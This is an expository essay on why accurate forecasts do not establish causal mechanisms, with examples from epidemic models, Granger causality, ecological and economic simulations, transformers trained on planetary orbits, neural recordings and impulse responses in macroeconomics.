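Consider two epidemic models, one with slow recovery (transmission rate 0.3 per day, recovery rate 0.1) and one with fast recovery (0.6 and 0.4). The early growth rate is transmission minus recovery, or 0.2 per day in both, so cases double about every three and a half days and both models forecast next week equally well. If the government cuts transmission by 40 per cent, the growth rate with slow recovery falls to 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, and the epidemic keeps growing. With fast recovery, it falls to 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04, and the epidemic shrinks. Without the cut, the models also differ in the final share of people infected, z, which is given by z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where the reproduction number R is how many people an early case infects in total. R is 3 with slow recovery and 1.5 with fast recovery, so z is about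 94 per cent in the first model and 58 per cent in the second.

The two models' forecasts do diverge as fewer people remain susceptible. Once a tenth of the population has caught the disease, growth is 0.17 a day with slow recovery and 0.14 with fast recovery. Even then, noisy case counts can obscure the difference, especially if testing misses an unknown share of infections. Evidence from outside the case counts distinguishes the models sooner. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1, and the early growth rate then gives β = 0.3. Epidemiologists used this kind of evidence to constrain the models with which they estimated the effects of COVID-19 policies.

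### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used the SIR model of epidemics to illustrate underspecification in machine learning. They generated data from the model itself, so only its two parameters had to be estimated. Different pairs of parameter values matched the early infections identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fitted pair depended on the arbitrary starting value.

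"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one test, a thousand genetic models predicted pressure inside the eye. They performed similarly on British patients like those in the training data, but their performance varied far more on patients of other backgrounds. A model's performance on the first group was only weakly correlated with its performance on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

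Underspecified models have nearly the same average error, but their individual predictions visibly differ, so they are not observationally equivalent in the strict sense. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, trained 19 neural network designs on 11 datasets and found that models with nearly equal accuracy often predicted changes in opposite directions. This is possible because average error does not depend on where the misses fall. For example, if the outcome is 0 twice, a forecast of −1 then 1 has the same squared error at each step as a forecast of 1 then −1, but the first predicts a rise and the second a fall.

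In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to forecast the next day's volatility of US shares (how much their prices move). They trained every combination of four network designs and three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training, 13 times each. On about 565,000 held-out observations, 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had statistically indistinguishable errors. To compare how the networks responded to a shock, they changed one past day's volatility, kept the other inputs at their averages, and recorded the effect on the forecast. In one network design, the choice of optimizer changed how strongly the forecast reacted to the latest day and how much it damped a large shock. When they used the forecasts to choose shares, the amount of trading differed by up to 58 per cent between portfolios with comparable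 returns for their risk (before trading costs).

When the networks started from the same values, their forecasts differed by only 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error. A simple linear model also had a lower average error than any of the networks. Cortesi and colleagues do not claim that any of the response curves describes the market, but any causal effect inferred from one of these networks would depend on the choice of optimizer. D'Amour and colleagues propose testing directly for the behaviour a model must have, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest such test that can decide between two candidates.

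### Defining a cause by improved prediction

In 1969 the econometrician Clive Granger proposed a definition of cause that can be tested directly by forecasting. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) presents it as follows: x Granger-causes y if the best forecast of y from the past of every variable has a smaller error variance than the best forecast that ignores the past of x. In a VAR, this means that at least one coefficient on past x in the equation for y is not zero. In the example with two orderings, that coefficient is 0.3, so x Granger-causes y, but y does not Granger-cause x.

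The Granger causality result is the same whichever variable acts first, even though y moves x by 0.6 within the period in the y-first version. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) lists the failure to detect effects within a single time step among the method's limitations. Observationally equivalent models always get the same result, because the definition of Granger causality depends only on the distribution of the data.

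Omitted variables are a more common difficulty. In Elvira's simplified model of the body, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither of those affects the other. Suppose breathing changes heart rate one moment later and blood pressure two moments later. If nobody records breathing, heart rate will help to predict blood pressure, even though changing heart rate would not change blood pressure. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) explain in *Clive Granger* that Granger's original idea avoided this problem by considering all possible variables. Nobody can apply that version, and with any shorter list, adding a variable can reverse the conclusion.

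Anticipation can also produce false causes. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) traces the definition of Granger causality to Granger's axiom that the future cannot influence the past, but expectations about the future can influence what people do now. Umbrella sales rise before rain because people have heard the weather forecast, so in a record of only umbrella sales and rain, umbrella sales Granger-cause rain. Similarly, a central bank that raises interest rates whenever it foresees inflation can make high rates look like a cause of inflation. The omitted variable is what people knew when they acted. Adding the weather forecast to the record would remove the predictive power of umbrella sales, but there is seldom a full record of what a bank's staff knew.

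The test can also miss a real cause. Suppose the first theory of money is true, and the bank can set money at −1.2 × output within the same quarter. That money changes next quarter's output by 0.5 × −1.2 = −0.6 times this quarter's output, which exactly cancels the 0.6 that would have carried over. Because the bank's policy works so well, output becomes pure noise and money does not help to predict it, even though an extra unit of money would still raise output by 0.5.

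Granger acknowledged in 1988 that his criterion does not imply true causality in general, according to *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023). One argument for using it anyway is that it is easy to apply to almost any record. Hendry and Teräsvirta say that Granger meant it as a test on new data, and was disappointed that people mostly used it on the data to which they had fitted their models. A stronger argument for the criterion is that predictive causality does imply structural causality under certain conditions, as the survey *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) notes. The main condition is causal sufficiency, which means that the record includes every common cause. When this condition plausibly holds, the test can provide evidence of causation, but the forecasts themselves do not show whether it holds.

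In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) used a modern version of Granger's test. They fitted a neural model to 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries from 1990 to 2019, removed one link at a time, and checked whether forecasts for 2020 to 2024 got worse. Removing links that seemed equally strong inside the model could have very different effects on the forecasts. They say this does not establish structural causes. They also did not retrain the model after removing a link, whereas Granger compared the best forecasts with and without a variable. If two indicators carry the same information and the model uses both, removing either one may make the forecasts worse, even though a retrained model could manage without it.

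### Which rivals the data can separate

Granger's criterion is a conditional-independence statement, as *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) notes. If x does not Granger-cause y, then y is independent of the past of x given the past of everything else. Causal models imply many such statements, and data can distinguish two models when one implies an independence that the other does not.

Suppose wolves affect the number of moose, moose affect the number of young trees, and there are no other links. Then among years with the same number of moose, the number of wolves carries no information about trees. If we regress trees on both moose and wolves and the coefficient on wolves is clearly not zero, the model is wrong. But the same independence holds if trees affect moose and moose affect wolves, or if moose affect both of the others, so the test cannot distinguish these three models.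 It can distinguish them from a model in which wolves and trees separately affect moose, because wolves and trees are then unrelated overall but become related once we hold moose fixed. The dates of the observations also help, since next year's trees cannot affect this year's moose.

The two orderings of x and y are a harder case. The x-first equations leave out two possible links, from last period's x to y and from last period's y to x, and tests would find that both coefficients are zero. The y-first equations leave out nothing, so no independence test can contradict them. They produce the same zeros through exact cancellation, for example 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.24 = 0. Many methods for discovering causes from data assume that such cancellations do not happen, so they would favour the x-first version. This assumption is often reasonable, but a central bank that successfully steadies output creates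 this kind of cancellation on purpose.

*Falsifying causal hypotheses in time series models with conditional-independence tests*, by Thorson, Bigman and colleagues, adapts an established conditional-independence test to ecological records. The procedure lists every pair of variables, at each lag, that the proposed model does not link directly, and the variables to hold fixed for each pair. It then runs a regression for each pair to get a p-value for the link that should be absent. Fisher's formula, minus twice the sum of the logarithms of the p-values, combines these into a single test of the model.

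In simulated records with two variables and 25 time points, the test gave a wrong model a p-value below 0.1 in about 60 per cent of cases, rising to 80 per cent with 50 time points. With four variables, lagged effects and only 25 time points, it rejected the *true* model in nearly 40 per cent of cases. Four variables and one lag can require up to 36 separate tests, which is a large number for 25 observations.

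On the real record of wolves and moose on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, from 1959 to 2019, the test firmly rejected a model in which moose affect wolves but not the reverse (p < 0.01). It did not reject a model in which only wolves affect moose, or one with effects in both directions (p > 0.9 for each). The simpler of these two models scored slightly better on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The data therefore support an effect of wolves on moose but do not establish whether moose also affect wolves.

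The result was more decisive for walleye pollock in the Gulf of Alaska. Thorson and colleagues asked why a spring survey finds a larger share of the stock in some years than in others. The test rejected a model in which sea temperature drives everything directly, and another in which temperature and the timing of spawning separately affect the survey. It did not reject a model in which temperature changes when the fish spawn, which then changes the share the survey finds (p = 0.7).

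Other methods, such as the PCMCI method Elvira describes, start without a hypothesis. PCMCI searches for the likely causes of each variable, then tests each link while holding those causes fixed. It can handle many variables and nonlinear effects. Both PCMCI and the test of Thorson and colleagues assume that no relevant variable is missing from the record. An unrecorded run of hard winters that affected both wolves and moose could make the two appear linked or hide a real link, and neither method would detect the error.

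## Tests where the true process is known

Independence tests ruled out some models of the wolves and moose on Isle Royale, but nobody knows the true effect of wolves on moose, so researchers can't check the surviving models against it. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true process because she wrote it. She can score a fitted model's forecasts on a later stretch of the simulated record and separately compare its coefficients, or the effects it predicts for interventions, with the true process. If accurate forecasts were a good sign that a model has the causes right, models that forecast better would also tend to match the true process more closely.

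### A population that never settles down

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations from four ecological models. The populations were chaotic, so two that were almost the same size would soon follow completely different paths. The researchers forecast each population with the model that had generated it, estimating the parameters from the record, and with "model-free" methods, which extrapolate from patterns in the record without an equation for population growth. The model-free methods forecast better, and the researchers suggested that they might be the most promising way forward for ecological prediction.

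Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does “model-free” forecasting really outperform the “true” model?*, repeated the exercise with the simplest of the four models, the logistic map:

next population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the current population, r is the growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, roughly the size the environment can support. With K = 1 and r = 3.7, populations that start at 0.40 and 0.41 are still close after five steps, at 0.91 and 0.92. After ten steps they are at 0.53 and 0.83.

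Hartig and Dormann generated 50 records of 100 steps each, with small random disturbances to the population and much larger errors, of about 20 per cent, in the counts. They fitted the model to the first half of each record and forecast the second half. The original fitting method gave estimates of r that were too low. This method in effect compares a long simulated path with the counts. Even with the right r, a slightly wrong starting point produces a path that soon diverges from the counts. With a smaller r, the population is stable and the path stays near the middle of the counts, so the fit looks better. The estimated errors in the counts were then too large, because they had to account for the fluctuations missing from the path.

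To fix this, Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 steps into short pieces, each with its own unknown starting point, so that the paths had no time to diverge. This made the estimates of r almost unbiased and the forecasts only a little worse than those from the true parameters. They concluded that the correct model now beat the model-free methods at short range, but they compared its errors with published ones and did not run the model-free methods themselves. They tested only one of the four models and conjectured that the approach would extend to the others. In both studies the forecasts started from the true population size, which a fishery manager would not know.

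Even so, the low, stable values of r, though wrong, had smaller errors than the true value at long range, after larger errors over the first few steps. Suppose the population in some distant year varies around its mean with a standard deviation of σ. A forecast of the mean will typically miss by σ. A path simulated from the true model also varies by σ, and by then it is uncorrelated with the real path, so the gap between them has a variance of 2σ² and the typical miss is about 1.4σ.

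This is consistent with the theorem that *The Forecast Trap* (2022) takes from Gneiting and Raftery, which says that under a proper scoring rule no forecast has a better expected score than the true process. The theorem is about forecasts that state a whole probability distribution, and Hartig and Dormann scored single paths by squared error. If the population far in the future is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected CRPS is 1.13σ for a single path from the true model, 0.80σ for the mean and 0.56σ for the model's full distribution of outcomes. The true model scores best when the forecaster runs it many times and reports that distribution.

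An ecologist who judged the models by long-range squared error would conclude that the population is steady and the counts are unreliable. But the simulated population does swing widely, because of its own growth.

Perretti and his colleagues also object to what they call "the true model myth", the idea that ecologists have the right equation. Hartig and Dormann's remedy recovers parameters when the equation is correct, but the equation for a real fishery is never exactly right. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* grants that biased estimates and wrong equations can both spoil a mechanistic forecast, but defends mechanistic models because ecologists can assess their reliability. They can check whether a fitted equation reproduces the record and, if it does, simulate more records from it to estimate how large its forecast errors are likely to be. The paper argues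 that there is no comparable way to assess nonparametric forecasts.

That argument applies well to the logistic map. As Hartig and Dormann themselves point out, a fitted population that hardly moves does not look like one that swings widely. Comparing their variability therefore reveals the bad fit even when it has smaller long-range errors. But this check has the same weakness as indirect inference, because a wrong equation may also reproduce the record.

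Epidemiologists have run a larger comparison on simulated data, although they scored only the forecasts. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* used Covasim, an established simulation of COVID-19 transmission, to generate a deliberately varied set of outbreaks. Fourteen models, some that represented transmission explicitly and others that only extrapolated, forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead. Every model was the most accurate at some point and the least accurate at another. Inferring a mechanism from the most accurate model would therefore have led to different conclusions for different outbreaks.

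### An economic model that cannot recover its own parameters

McDonald and Shalizi did a similar exercise with the Smets and Wouters model. They estimated 36 of its parameters from US data beginning in 1956, then treated the fitted model as the true process and generated 100 artificial histories from it. For each history, they re-estimated the parameters with 25 years of data, then 30, and so on up to 275, and forecast the following 250 years. Each search for the best parameters started at the true values, so it could not fail simply by never trying them.

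The average forecast error fell until the estimates used about 100 years of data, then levelled off slightly above the error of the true parameters. The parameter errors levelled off too, although many individual estimates were still far from the true values. The estimate of how strongly labour supply responds to wages was about 93 per cent too low. The simulated data contained almost no information about how far wages follow past inflation. The fitted model forecasts nearly as well as the true one, but an economist who used it to work out whether higher wages would bring more people into work would get a badly wrong answer.

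McDonald and Shalizi rightly call the forecasts dismal, but the true parameters did not forecast much better. Most of the error therefore came from the shocks in the model, and wrong parameters added little. The fit to past data was no better a guide to whether the parameters were right. Parameters estimated from 250 years of data fitted the simulated record better than the theoretical long-run limit for the true parameters until the record was about 12,000 years long.

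These results are compatible with those of Minford and colleagues, whose indirect inference test rejected most false versions of the same model. Minford and colleagues changed all the coefficients at once, which alters many patterns in the data. In McDonald and Shalizi's work, the errors arose from the estimation itself, which tended towards parameter combinations that barely alter those patterns. A test can therefore detect most arbitrary errors and still leave some parameters almost undetermined.

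Some of the estimates were also correlated across the simulated histories. The estimate of how sluggishly wages adjust had a correlation of 0.43 with the estimate of how gradually the central bank moves its interest rate, so a mistake about the bank's rule tends to come with a mistake about wages. Economists built models of this type so that the parameters describing households and firms would stay the same when the central bank changes its behaviour. The correlation does not show that real wage-setting would shift with policy, because the bank's behaviour was the same in every simulation. McDonald and Shalizi are unsure whether a correlation of this size is large enough to worry about.

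McDonald and Shalizi also ran a test on real data. The model takes seven series: hours worked, the interest rate, inflation, output, consumption, investment and wages. They shuffled the labels, so that output might be entered as inflation and wages as output. Seven series can be arranged in 5,040 ways, 5,039 of them wrong. For each order, they estimated the model on the first 200 quarters and forecast the remaining 51, then counted how many wrong orders did better than the right one.

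| Measure | Wrong orders that beat the right order |
|---|---|
| Squared error, as an average proportional change across series (held-out quarters) | 38% |
| Squared error, relative to each series' variance (held-out quarters) | 51% |
| Likelihood (held-out quarters) | 8% |
| Likelihood with a penalty for departing from prior beliefs (first 200 quarters) | 0% |

Nonsensical orders had a lower squared forecast error than the real order about half the time, but none of them fitted the first 200 quarters better once the penalty was included. Several differences between the two measures help explain this.

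Squared error scores each series separately and ignores the model's forecast uncertainty. The likelihood also depends on the width of the forecast ranges and on whether errors in different series were correlated as the model implies. Using the likelihood instead of squared error on the same 51 quarters cuts the share of successful wrong orders to 8 per cent.

The penalised measure covers a longer period and penalises parameters far from economists' prior beliefs. Economists formed those beliefs with the series in their proper places, so a wrong order starts at a disadvantage. Some of the agreement between the model and the right order may therefore come from the beliefs rather than the data. McDonald and Shalizi make the related point that a Bayesian reading of the result assumes the model is true and the beliefs are sound.

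The held-out period, 2006 to 2018, was also unusual. The model's forecasts were slow to reflect the 2009 recession and then kept predicting a strong recovery that never came. Such a shift in a series' normal level ruins forecasts however good the model's causal claims are. Relative to the variance of each series, the model with the right order had a forecast error of 1.39, the best wrong order had 0.53, and forecasting each series' average would have given about 1. Many wrong orders could therefore beat the right one by predicting smaller movements.

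The fit to the first fifty years, helped by the prior beliefs, clearly distinguished the right order from the scrambled ones, although the forecasts for the next twelve years did not. McDonald and Shalizi describe the penalised measure as very flat, because 19 per cent of the wrong orders came within 10 per cent of the right one. But the measure is a logarithm, and its value for the right order was 1,145, so a gap of 10 per cent is about 115 units. Even a gap of 10 units means that the penalised likelihood of one version is some 22,000 times that of the other.

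An economist could also argue that the published series for hours worked may not match what the theory means by labour, and that another series might represent it better. McDonald and Shalizi accept that this is possible, but nobody could then be sure what any of the model's parameters refer to. Whatever the explanation, their test result is a problem for the Smets and Wouters model, because people use it for the particular roles its variables are supposed to play. McDonald and Shalizi say that other economic models might do just as badly and invite economists to check.

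### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a cleaner test, because a single known law governs the data and forecasts can be almost perfect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The model had 109 million adjustable parameters. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

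Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned about the force behind the orbits. They trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already represented gravity in some form should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

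They repeated the further training on 10,000 simulated solar systems and then applied symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for the network's predictions on each of five samples. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The search recovered Newton's law on every sample when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, so the search method did not cause the failures.

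Part of the test may have been unfair. The simulated planets were much lighter than their suns, and Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so a planet's own mass had almost no effect on its path. A planet twice as heavy is pulled twice as hard but is also twice as hard to move. The positions therefore determine its acceleration but reveal almost nothing about the force on it, while the comparison model was given the masses. This objection does not explain why three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions.

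Vafa and colleagues also gave the network 100 small artificial tasks, in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different situations and different answers for planets in nearly identical situations. The researchers conclude that it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

An experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Networks trained on the moves of millions of games learned to choose a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded it only for telling which moves were legal, which doesn't require distinguishing between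 boards with the same legal moves. Economists would call such boards observationally equivalent with respect to the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the failure with planets to how the data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal coordinates matched the real ones only roughly (R² of 0.86). Such imprecise positions would make it very hard for the network to learn an inverse-square law.

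Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as plain numbers. They added noise to the positions during training, which taught it to correct its own small errors instead of letting them build up until the planet fell into the sun. Then they varied how many past positions it could see. To find out what it represented, they used linear probes, regressions that try to read a quantity off a network's internal numbers. The results depended strongly on the length of the history:

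| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the force (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| How well a probe reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Forecast error | larger | smaller |

The network represented Newton's force when it was given a short history, but fitted Kepler's ellipses when it was given a long one. The version that fitted ellipses forecast better because a hundred positions average out noise that two cannot. Selecting by forecast accuracy would therefore have favored the version that did not represent the force.

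For an undisturbed planet, forecasts from an ellipse are as correct as forecasts from the force, because Newton's law implies an elliptical orbit. The forecasts differ after something disturbs the planet. Suppose a passing object increases the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by a tenth. The orbit becomes an ellipse whose long axis is about 27 per cent longer than the old diameter, well within the range of orbits in the training data. Someone who computes the force can forecast correctly again as soon as she has two positions from after the push, but someone who fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions will be wrong for some time, because those positions come from two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism can cope reliably with situations outside its training data.

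They restricted the history to two positions because in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the current one and the one before, so they already knew something about the answer. *From Kepler to Newton* stresses in its plain-language summary that a few simple assumptions made the difference, not more data or a larger network. It presents the preference for recent events as a general principle, but the choice of exactly two positions comes from physics. Lemos and colleagues went further in 2023. According to Vafa and colleagues, they built Newton's laws of motion into the design of a neural network trained on orbits and recovered the law of gravitation from it.

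These assumptions play the same role as identifying assumptions in economics. With Newton's laws built in, only the form of the force has to be learned from the data. In a field without established laws, a researcher would have to guess how many past values matter, and Liu and colleagues' results show that choosing that number by forecast accuracy can give the wrong one.

### Neurons outside the recording

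The planetary data included all the positions, but neuroscientists record only a small part of the circuit they want to explain. They often fit an artificial network to the recorded activity and then study that network in place of the brain. Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated a "teacher" circuit and fitted a "student" network to the activity of only some of its neurons. The student could acquire attractors that the teacher did not have. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a circuit returns by itself, and neuroscientists often use attractors to explain memory. In some of the teachers, activity simply passed from one group of neurons to the next. The mismatch arose even when the individual units in the two networks behaved alike.

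Two neurons are enough to show why. Neuron A keeps four fifths of its activity from one moment to the next and also receives random input. Neuron B has no memory and copies what A did a moment earlier:

A next = 0.8 × A now + random input

B next = A now

Suppose the electrode records only B. Because B is a delayed copy of A, its record obeys

B next = 0.8 × B now + random input

A model fitted to that record will forecast B as well as any model can from B's past alone, but it will represent B as sustaining its own activity. If an experimenter stimulates B by one unit, the fitted model predicts that B will be 0.8 units higher than it would otherwise have been after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. In the true circuit the effect is gone after one step, because nothing in it depends on B. A longer recording of B would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

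Recording A as well would expose the mistake, because A's previous value predicts B perfectly. In a real cortex, nobody knows which of the many unrecorded neurons corresponds to A. Published models of attractors in the brain may still be right, but the result of Qian and colleagues means that a student network that matches the recordings is weak evidence for an attractor. Stimulating the recorded neurons would be a much better test.

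### From simulated series to real ones

How far these results apply to real systems depends on the conclusion. A single simulation in which a model forecasts accurately but has the wrong mechanism refutes the claim that accurate forecasts guarantee the right one. A simulation can also show that a method will not work in practice. If an economist cannot recover her model's parameters from 275 years of data that the model produced, she will not recover them from a real economy, whose technology and institutions change long before 275 years have passed.

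A success in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the researcher has supplied the conditions for it. Hartig and Dormann recovered the growth rate because they knew the equation, and Liu and colleagues obtained forces because they knew that two positions were enough. Simulations also cannot show how often scientists' models of real systems get the causes wrong, because the failure rate in a simulation depends on the noise, record length and hidden variables that the researcher chose.

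Some researchers narrow the gap by starting from real material. McDonald and Shalizi set the parameters of their artificial economy by fitting it to US data. Others build physical devices whose wiring they know. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, ran a long set of purely artificial tests and then added a known change to real series. They studied nine time-series foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3. Such models are large networks trained in advance on many series so that they can forecast a new one without being refitted.

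In the artificial tests, Yang and colleagues generated series from thirteen laws, such as a linear trend, an oscillation or a decay towards an average. They made pairs of 256-step histories with identical random noise and a difference in just one parameter, such as the slope of the trend. The generating process determined how the next 16 steps should differ. They compared this difference with the one between the model's two forecasts. For example, if the second history climbs faster by 0.1 per step, the second forecast should also rise 0.1 per step faster than the first. A response score of 1 means that the forecasts changed as much as they should, given what can be inferred from a noisy history. A score of 0.5 means that they changed half as much, and a negative score means that they changed in the wrong direction.

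The main comparison covered seven of the laws. Over the 63 combinations of model and law, the median score was 0.46, and only 15 scores were within 20 per cent of the ideal. On linear trends, three of the models scored between −0.45 and −0.82, meaning that their forecasts tended to rise less steeply when the history rose more steeply.

Yang and colleagues also used linear probes, as Liu and colleagues had. In 42 of the 63 combinations, a probe could estimate the parameter from the network's internal numbers almost as well as an ideal observer could. In 20 of those 42, the forecast responded less than half as much as it should have, or in the wrong direction. A probe could recover the slope almost exactly even from the three models with the reversed trends. A successful probe therefore does not show that a network uses the quantity when it forecasts. This weakens the evidence from Liu and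 colleagues' probes a little, though a network that is given only two positions has few ways to predict the third without something equivalent to the force.

Yang and colleagues could get the correct response in all 63 combinations by editing the networks' internal numbers. The altered histories changed those numbers in almost entirely different directions from the edits. The effective edits could be summarised compactly, but this does not show that the network had stored the law, because the edits were just as compact in 51 of the 63 combinations when the researchers shuffled the target responses among the inputs. They therefore use "causal" only for the effect of an edit on the forecast, and make no claim about the causes of the series itself.

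These scores measure how a model responds when the researcher changes one feature of the history and already knows what the effect should be, which an accuracy score does not test. They do not measure forecast accuracy, so they do not show whether the more accurate foundation models respond more correctly.

Yang and colleagues also tested real data by adding a trend or a wave to recorded series, again in matched pairs with the same background. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, the response to an added trend had the wrong sign at every strength, from −1.40 for the weakest to −0.62 for the strongest. When the same models were given an equally strong trend on top of other real series, the response was 0.89 for electricity use and 0.71 for weather. The added trend was known exactly in every case, but whether the forecasts moved in the right direction depended on the series it was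 added to.

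## Impulse responses: how a model reacts to a shock

Yang and colleagues could score how their foundation models reacted to the trend because they had added it themselves and knew what it should do to the forecast. An economist who wants to know how output reacts to a surprise rise in interest rates has no known correct answer to check against. She can still work out what her model implies by running it with and without the surprise and subtracting the second path from the first. Whether the difference also describes the economy depends on assumptions that forecasts can't justify.

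### Two runs and a subtraction

Suppose that in the two-equation economy output is again 1 point above normal and the interest rate is 2 points above normal. In the run with the shock, the central bank unexpectedly sets the rate 3 points above normal instead.

| | Output without the shock | Output with the shock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One quarter later | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
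| Two quarters later | −0.020 | −0.320 | −0.300 |
| Three quarters later | −0.278 | −0.604 | −0.326 |

The last column is the impulse response of output to a one-point rate shock. It would be the same from any starting point, because in a linear model the starting point contributes equally to both runs and cancels out. The calculation therefore reduces to a formula:

response after h quarters = Aʰ × B

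A is the lag matrix, which holds the coefficients on last quarter's values. Its rows here are (0.8, −0.2) for output and (0.3, 0.7) for the interest rate. B is the impact matrix, and each of its columns lists how far one shock moves each variable in the quarter it strikes. The column for the rate shock above is (0, 1) because output does not move at once and the rate rises by one point. Multiplying this column by A once per quarter gives (−0.2, 0.7) after one quarter, (−0.30, 0.43) after two and (−0.326, 0.211) after three. A model with more lags needs a longer sum at each step but works the same way.

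Impulse responses can also be added together. If the bank surprised everyone with an extra point in three successive quarters, output three quarters after the first surprise would be 0.326 + 0.300 + 0.200 = 0.83 points lower. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2025) uses this property to argue that a model with the right impulse responses will also respond correctly to any small push from outside, however it varies over time. This assumes that repeated pushes do not change the system's rules, but as Stock and Watson warned, people who notice a new policy may change their behaviour.

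### When the starting point matters

In a nonlinear model, the response to a shock can depend on the starting point and on the shock's sign and size. Suppose half of the gap between output and its normal level remains a quarter later when output is above normal, and nine tenths remains when it is below, so slumps last longer than booms. If output starts at normal, a shock of +1 leaves it 0.5 higher a quarter later, but a shock of −1 leaves it 0.9 lower. If output starts 2 above normal, a shock of −1 lowers next quarter's output by only 0.5, because output stays above normal. A shock of −4 pushes it into a slump and lowers next quarter's output by 2.8, or 0.7 per point of shock.

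Random disturbances complicate matters further, since a later disturbance may also tip the economy from boom to slump. In 1996 the econometricians Gary Koop, Hashem Pesaran and Simon Potter proposed a general definition that allows for all this:

response = average outcome given the history and the shock − average outcome given the history alone

To calculate an impulse response, a researcher fixes a history, simulates many possible futures with the shock and many without, and subtracts the average without the shock from the average with it. In a nonlinear model, the result depends on the history and on the sign and size of the shock, so a single published curve describes either one case or an average over many.

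Falasca calculates responses in a similar way, with 100,000 simulated paths, and also takes the difference in variance. A shock can make the future more or less uncertain even if it barely changes the average. A linear model with constant noise cannot show this, because the shock moves every path by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

### Where the impact matrix comes from

A forecaster estimates A from the data, because A contains the coefficients of the forecasting equations. She needs B only to interpret her errors, and the data do not determine B.

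Suppose the surprises in output and in the interest rate are uncorrelated and equally variable. The obvious reading is that neither variable affects the other within the quarter, as in the calculation above. But perhaps a rate one point higher lowers output by 0.4 within the quarter, and the bank raises the rate by 0.4 for each extra point of output. Shocks to output then push the two variables in the same direction, and shocks to the rate push them in opposite directions. If the two kinds of shock are equally large, the correlations cancel. Every forecast and every typical error is the same on both readings, as with the two orderings of x and y, but the response to a one-point rise in the rate is not:

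| Response of output | At once | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect within the quarter | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Effects within the quarter | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.53 | −0.48 |

Economists have several ways of choosing between such readings, and each rests on an assumption from outside the forecasts.

The oldest way to identify a shock is ordering, in which the researcher assumes that some variables do not react to the shock until the next period. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version for monetary policy. The researcher takes the part of the federal funds rate that past data and current output and inflation do not explain, and treats it as the policy shock. This requires that output and inflation do not respond to the shock within the period, which is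 more plausible for a month than for a year. The same assumption would fail for share prices, which react within minutes. The method also requires that the model's variables capture everything the central bank was reacting to, including its staff's inflation forecasts. Omitting those forecasts is a common explanation for the "price puzzle", in which prices appear to rise after a rate increase.

An outside instrument is a separate measurement that moves with the shock of interest but not with any other shock. One example is the jump in an asset price in a narrow window around a central bank's policy announcement, when little else is likely to have moved the price. But investors may also learn from the announcement what the bank thinks about the economy, in which case the jump mixes a policy shock with news. An instrument that explains little of the variation in policy also gives unreliable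 estimates.

Narrative records are another source. Christina and David Romer read the Federal Reserve's internal records to find occasions when it tightened policy for reasons other than the current state of output. This approach assumes that the documents record the real reasons and that the researcher classifies them correctly. There are usually few such episodes, and the researcher knows what happened afterwards, which may influence the classification.

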